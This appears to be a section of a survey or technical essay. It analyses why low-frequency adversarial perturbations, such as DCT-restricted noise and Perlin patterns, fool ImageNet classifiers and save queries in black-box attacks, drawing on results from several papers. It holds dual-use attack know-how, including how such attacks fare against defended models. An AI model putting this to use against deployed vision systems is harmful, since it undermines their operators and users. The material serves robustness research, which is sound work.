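Experiments on ImageNet classifiers support the first explanation, which concerns the density of adversarial directions. An attacker with gradients does worse without the high frequencies, which suggests that the shortest perturbation is not low-frequency. The number of dimensions is not all that matters either, because a random selection of frequencies works less well than the lowest ones.

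### Random noise at different cutoffs

Guo and colleagues tested density without running an attack. They drew random noise from the lowest $rd \times rd$ DCT coefficients at a series of fixed L2 lengths up to 20, added it to 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how often it fooled ResNet-50. The noise succeeded most often with $r$ near 1/8 and least often at $r = 1$, where the noise covers all frequencies.

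Cutoffs far below 1/8 did worse again. In the flat-boundary model, success at a given length depends on the average squared size of the boundary normal's coefficients below the cutoff. Raising the cutoff can increase that average only if the added coefficients have a larger average squared size than those already included. The frequencies to which ResNet-50 is most sensitive therefore seem to lie below 1/8 but above the bottom of the spectrum.

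The test mostly describes borderline images. The shortest perturbation that a white-box attack finds for this network typically has an L2 length of about 2. If the boundary were flat and that far away, random noise across all 150,528 dimensions would need a length of about 800 to have a 16% chance of crossing it, and low-frequency noise at $r = 1/8$ would need about 160. Noise of length 20 can therefore change the label only if the image is already very close to the boundary or the boundary bends towards it.

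### Procedural patterns that fool many images

Co and colleagues ran a similar test of Perlin noise, using each pattern as a universal perturbation, which the attacker adds unchanged to many images. They generated 1,000 Perlin patterns and 1,000 Gabor patterns, which consist of many small striped patches. The baseline was 10,000 random-noise patterns that raised or lowered every colour value by 16 levels. No Perlin or Gabor pattern could change a value by more than 16 levels, so none had a larger L2 norm than the baseline.

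The table gives error rates for Inception-v3 on 5,000 images. The network misclassifies 22.3% of them without any noise.

| | Random noise | Gabor noise | Perlin noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest pattern | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| Median pattern | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| Strongest pattern | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |
| Images that at least one pattern fools | 46.8% | 89.2% | 93.6% |

The median Perlin pattern adds about 35 percentage points to the error rate, compared with 5 for random noise. Adversarial directions are much more common among these patterns than among independent pixel changes.

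The sine function in this version of Perlin noise adds sharp bands, so this doesn't show that smoother noise is better. On the undefended networks, thinner bands tended to fool more images. With Gabor noise, wider stripes fooled more images on every network. An adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 was more vulnerable to the broad patterns of both kinds of noise.

Smoothness alone is also a poor explanation for results with two other kinds of noise. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) reports that Simplex and Worley noise make stronger universal perturbations than Perlin noise. Simplex noise is similar to Perlin noise but lacks its directional artefacts. Worley noise sets each pixel by its distance from randomly scattered points, which produces cells with sharp creases between them. In all these patterns, neighbouring pixels tend to change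 together, and that may matter more than the absence of edges.

### The shortest perturbation is not low-frequency

Guo and colleagues also ran a white-box test, using the Carlini-Wagner attack on ResNet-50, which shows how small a perturbation each low-frequency subspace allows. The last two columns of the table are calculations, and the final one uses the $\sqrt{N/m}$ rule for random subspaces.

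| $r$ | Dimensions | Success | Mean squared error | Length relative to $r = 1$ | Same, for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 100% | $2.78 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | $6.94 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.6 | 8 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | $1.61 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2.4 | 16 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56% | $1.56 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2.4 | 32 |

The perturbations at $r = 1/8$, which Guo and colleagues call near-optimal, are 1.6 times as long as the unrestricted ones. This would not happen if the shortest perturbations were already low-frequency.

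When the boundary is flat, restricting the attack to a subspace multiplies the squared error by the inverse of the share of the normal's squared length that lies in the subspace. The ratio of 2.5 at $r = 1/8$ implies a share of 40%, so about 60% of the shortest perturbation's squared length lies above the cutoff. That 60% is spread over 63 times as many coefficients as the other 40%, so the average low-frequency coefficient carries about 42 times as much squared length as the average high-frequency one.

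The 40% is probably too high for any single point on the boundary, because the attack, unlike a random step, can move to a part of the boundary that suits the restriction. Li and colleagues measured the gradient more directly and found only a quarter of its squared length in a subspace four times as large, although they used a different network.

The error is slightly lower at $r = 1/32$ than at $r = 1/16$, although every perturbation available at 1/32 is also available at 1/16. This is probably because the average covers only successful attacks, which at $r = 1/32$ are the easier 56%.

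### Masks with equal numbers of frequencies

The table compares low frequencies with a theoretical random subspace. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, made the comparison by experiment. They used four masks, each of which keeps the same number of DCT coefficients:

- The low mask keeps the lowest $n \times n$ block.
- The high mask removes a low-frequency block just large enough to leave $n^2$ coefficients.
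- The middle mask removes equal numbers of low and high frequencies.
- The random mask keeps randomly chosen rows and columns of coefficients, with results averaged over three draws.

The experiments used $n$ = 256, 128, 64 and 32 on 299 × 299 images, which keeps between 73% and 1.1% of the coefficients. The attack was the momentum iterative method, a gradient attack that had won a 2017 competition. It could change any colour value by at most 16 levels in untargeted attacks, which took one or ten gradient steps, and by at most 32 levels in targeted attacks, which took ten.

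The low mask beat the other three in every setting. Blurring the perturbation or reducing its resolution gave the same pattern of results as the low mask. If only the number of dimensions mattered, the random mask would have done as well as the low mask, so its worse performance is strong evidence against the third explanation, at least for gradient attacks.

The comparison with the unrestricted attack depends on the target:

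| Target | Low mask against no mask |
|---|---|
| NASNet, undefended | worse |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | better with one step and in targeted attacks, slightly worse in untargeted attacks with ten steps |
| The same network behind four leading 2017 defences, with gradients from the network alone | much better |
| Untargeted transfer to defended models | much better |
| Transfer between undefended models | no gain |

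Sharma and colleagues conclude that low-frequency perturbations exploit a weakness that the defences share, and are not more effective in general. This seems to conflict with the results of LF-BA, which reduced the number of queries several-fold on an undefended ResNet-50.

### Why gradients change the result

The two results are compatible because restricting the perturbation to low frequencies affects each attacker differently. An attacker with gradients gets the best direction in all dimensions at once, so giving up the high frequencies doesn't speed up its search and only makes the perturbation larger. A random walk has to guess the direction, and good guesses become rarer with every extra dimension.

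In the flat-boundary model, if the subspace holds 40% of the normal's squared length in 1/64 of the dimensions, the white-box attacker's perturbation becomes 1.6 times as long, while an ideal random walk needs about 26 times fewer queries. LF-BA's measured gain was far smaller, with 2 to 6 times fewer iterations. The model is expected to overestimate the gain, since 40% is probably too high and a real walk cannot always use the best step sizes.

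Sharma and colleagues noticed a related effect on the adversarially trained network. The low-frequency mask helped when the attack had one gradient step but not when it had ten. They describe the low-frequency prior as useful when the search is too short for the unrestricted attack to succeed reliably.

*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct support, from a query-limited attack on the same kind of network that Guo and colleagues used. The attack estimates gradients from the class probabilities that the target returns. Reza and colleagues varied the cutoff in targeted attacks that had to replace ResNet-50's top two labels with two chosen ones. The table gives the median L2 distance over 100 images.

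| Queries | $r = 1$ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 15.82 | 12.55 | 11.74 | 9.29 | 11.72 | 10.22 |
| 8,000 | 10.30 | 8.47 | 7.05 | 5.72 | 6.40 | 6.92 |

Every restricted version beats the unrestricted one. At $r = 1/4$, the attack gets closer with 4,000 queries than the full-space version does with 8,000, so the prior saves more than half the queries on an undefended network. The best cutoff is higher than in the random-noise test of Guo and colleagues, but with 100 images the differences between 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8 may be partly due to chance.

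None of these experiments included a hard-label walk with the middle, high or random mask. The break-even condition predicts that a random selection of frequencies would not reduce the number of queries on average, and that high frequencies would increase the number on an ImageNet model.

### Distance to the boundary at each frequency

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the distance to the decision boundary in different parts of the spectrum. They took small, equal-sized blocks of DCT coefficients along the diagonal from the lowest frequencies to the highest. Within each block, they used DeepFool to find the shortest perturbation that changes the label, whose length they call the margin. If the boundary is flat, the margin is inversely proportional to the length of the boundary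 normal's component in that block, which is the quantity a sampling prior depends on.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the margin was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, it was roughly even across the spectrum. When the researchers replaced the cosine waves with a random set of perpendicular directions, the differences in margin disappeared, which is consistent with the failure of the random mask.

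Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues say their analysis explains why low-frequency attacks need fewer queries. The analysis supports the density claim for ImageNet, but a small margin in low-frequency blocks does not make the overall shortest perturbation low-frequency, because there are many more high-frequency blocks and their small contributions add up.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* seems at first to contradict this result. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave at a time to the image, each with the same L2 norm, and recorded the error rate. Normally trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were highly sensitive to every frequency tested except the lowest.

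The ImageNet map of Yin and colleagues stops at 31 full waves across the image, a frequency ratio of about 0.28 for a 224-pixel image, so it leaves out most of the frequencies at which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found large margins. The map shows little sensitivity at its centre, where the frequencies are lowest. This fits the weak results of very coarse noise in both the random-noise test and Brunner's Perlin runs. The useful frequencies on ImageNet seem to be low compared with pixel noise, but higher than those of noise with only a few blobs across the image.

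The waves, with an L2 norm of 15.7 on ImageNet, were also much larger than an optimised perturbation. A network's response to a large fixed wave may not match how its decision boundary is oriented near the original image.

Yin and colleagues then examined PGD perturbations and found that, for the normally trained network, these spread evenly over all frequencies. The researchers warn that such statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation. The frequency spectrum of finished adversarial examples is therefore weak evidence about their density, especially for a Boundary Attack, where high frequencies from the starting image can remain at the end of the walk.

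### How much depends on the training data

The CIFAR-10 result suggests that the low-frequency prior holds for certain data sets, not for neural networks in general. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this by mirroring the DCT of every image, so that low and high frequencies changed places, and training new networks on the result. For ImageNet and MNIST, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, although the new curve was not an exact mirror image of the old one. The networks' design had therefore not forced the small margins into the low frequencies. On such a network, LF-BA would search the low frequencies even though the small margins were in the high ones.

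In a second test, they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. The network trained on these images had large margins at high frequencies, yet its accuracy on the original images fell by only about 3 percentage points. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified just 27% of the filtered images correctly, so it had relied on high frequencies even though a network can classify nearly as well without them.

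*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure, the DCT of the gradient with respect to the perturbation. In normally trained networks, the gradient was strongest at high frequencies for CIFAR-10 and at low to middle frequencies for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet. The pattern held for ResNet-18 and VGG-16, under both L2 and L∞ attacks.

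Maiya and colleagues also trained networks while randomly deleting frequencies from the images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

Sharma and colleagues also found that low-frequency restrictions only hurt their attack on CIFAR-10. They attributed this to the small images, which they thought were too low-dimensional to have a rich spectrum. Maiya and colleagues tested that explanation by shrinking ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet images before training. The low-to-middle pattern remained, which suggests that the cause is the data set's content, not its resolution.

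A hard-label attacker might still benefit from restricting frequencies on CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network that misclassifies 12.9% of clean images. The unrestricted attack raised the error to 54.6%, and the attack limited to a sixteenth of the coefficients raised it to 37.0%. If both figures include the clean errors, the restricted attack kept 58% of the effect. The restriction weakens an attack that uses gradients, but it could help a random walk, which would have fewer dimensions to search.

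These studies also define "low" differently. Maiya and colleagues divide the spectrum into 64 frequencies and call the lower half low, whereas LF-BA at $r = 1/8$ keeps 1/64 of all coefficients. The ImageNet finding of Maiya and colleagues is consistent with the prior of Guo and colleagues, but equally consistent with a much higher cutoff.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, and Tiny ImageNet models mainly to low ones. The studies disagree about whether CIFAR-10 models are more sensitive to high frequencies or show no clear preference, but all of them find that CIFAR-10 differs from the ImageNet family. Savings measured on ImageNet may therefore not carry over to medical scans, satellite images or other data with a different spectrum.

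### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training raises margins at all frequencies, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that it raises them most at high frequencies. Low frequencies then make up a larger part of the remaining weakness, which explains why the masks of Sharma and colleagues helped mainly on defended models. The low-frequency attack performed about as well on defended models as on undefended ones, while the unrestricted attack performed much worse on defended models.

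Adversarial training may even make a network less robust to noise at the lowest frequencies. When Yin and colleagues added random noise from a very narrow low-frequency band to CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained network had more than twice the error rate of the normally trained one.

Co and colleagues suggest that the low frequencies were left unprotected because the training examples contained mostly high-frequency perturbations. Measurements by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues on CIFAR-10 count against this. During adversarial training, the perturbations had nearly all their energy at low frequencies, yet the margins grew most at high ones. The network seems to stop using high-frequency features altogether when training moves the images slightly in other directions. It is unclear whether the same happens on ImageNet, where Co and colleagues used a network trained on examples made for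 other models.

On this evidence, a low-frequency prior should save more queries on an adversarially trained model than on an ordinary one. The hard-label results are mixed. Perlin noise helped considerably in the 2018 challenge, but DPAttack's frequency prior helped less on a robust network than on an undefended transformer.

### Transformers

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity from the Fourier transform of a model's input gradient. They found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its architecture as well as the data set and training method.

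*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples account for much of the damage in convolutional networks, while the low and middle frequencies do so in vision transformers. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of transformer failures, reports that vision transformers also rely strongly on the phase of low-frequency waves, which determines where the light and dark parts of an image fall. Changes to phase fool them more easily than they fool a ResNet.

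If transformers are more sensitive to low frequencies, a low-frequency subspace should save more queries on them. In the hard-label benchmark, however, subspaces saved less on Swin, a transformer, than on Inception-v4.

Two networks are too few to settle the question, and they differ in image size and accuracy as well as architecture. The 2025 comparison also uses finished adversarial examples, which reflect the attack that made them, as Yin and colleagues warn. Measuring the input gradient at the boundary points that a hard-label search visits would be more relevant, and an attacker could estimate that gradient on a surrogate transformer.

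### Smooth noise is easier to see

All the savings so far are measured at equal L2 perturbation length. If people notice smooth noise more easily than pixel noise of the same length, the low-frequency attack has an easier task, and part of its saving comes from the distance measure.

This objection deserves serious consideration. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affects robustness, cites experiments in which people were generally more sensitive to changes at low frequencies than at high ones. Co and colleagues make the same point about their own patterns. Sharma and colleagues found that with a limit of 16 brightness levels, perturbations from the low mask were visible at $n = 128$ and below, while unrestricted ones were not. The visible patterns did not change what the images appeared to show.

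Maiya and colleagues disagree and report that low-frequency perturbations are imperceptible on the larger data sets. Perturbation size may explain the difference, since their standard limit for ImageNet was 4 levels. The success thresholds in the Boundary Attack experiments allow a typical change of about 8 levels for LF-BA and 13 for the BBA. Both are closer to the sizes at which Sharma and colleagues could see the pattern.

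The objection affects the practical claim that a prior reduces the number of queries needed for an equally well-hidden attack. The geometric finding that low-frequency directions are denser in adversarial examples at equal L2 length still holds, because it does not depend on what people can see.

As a rough estimate from the inverse-square rule for an ideal random walk, a prior that saves a factor of 3 would lose its whole advantage if smooth noise had to be $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ times shorter to be equally hard to see. A prior that saves a factor of 6 would lose its advantage if the noise had to be about 2.4 times shorter.

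Guo and colleagues' results at two distance limits allow a similar check. LF-BA needed a mean of 2,926 iterations to reach the stricter limit, while the Gaussian walk needed a median of 2,010 to reach the usual one, which is about 1.8 times as lenient. Comparing a mean with a median exaggerates how many more iterations LF-BA needed. Even so, a visibility penalty of this size could remove much of the saving from the noise itself.
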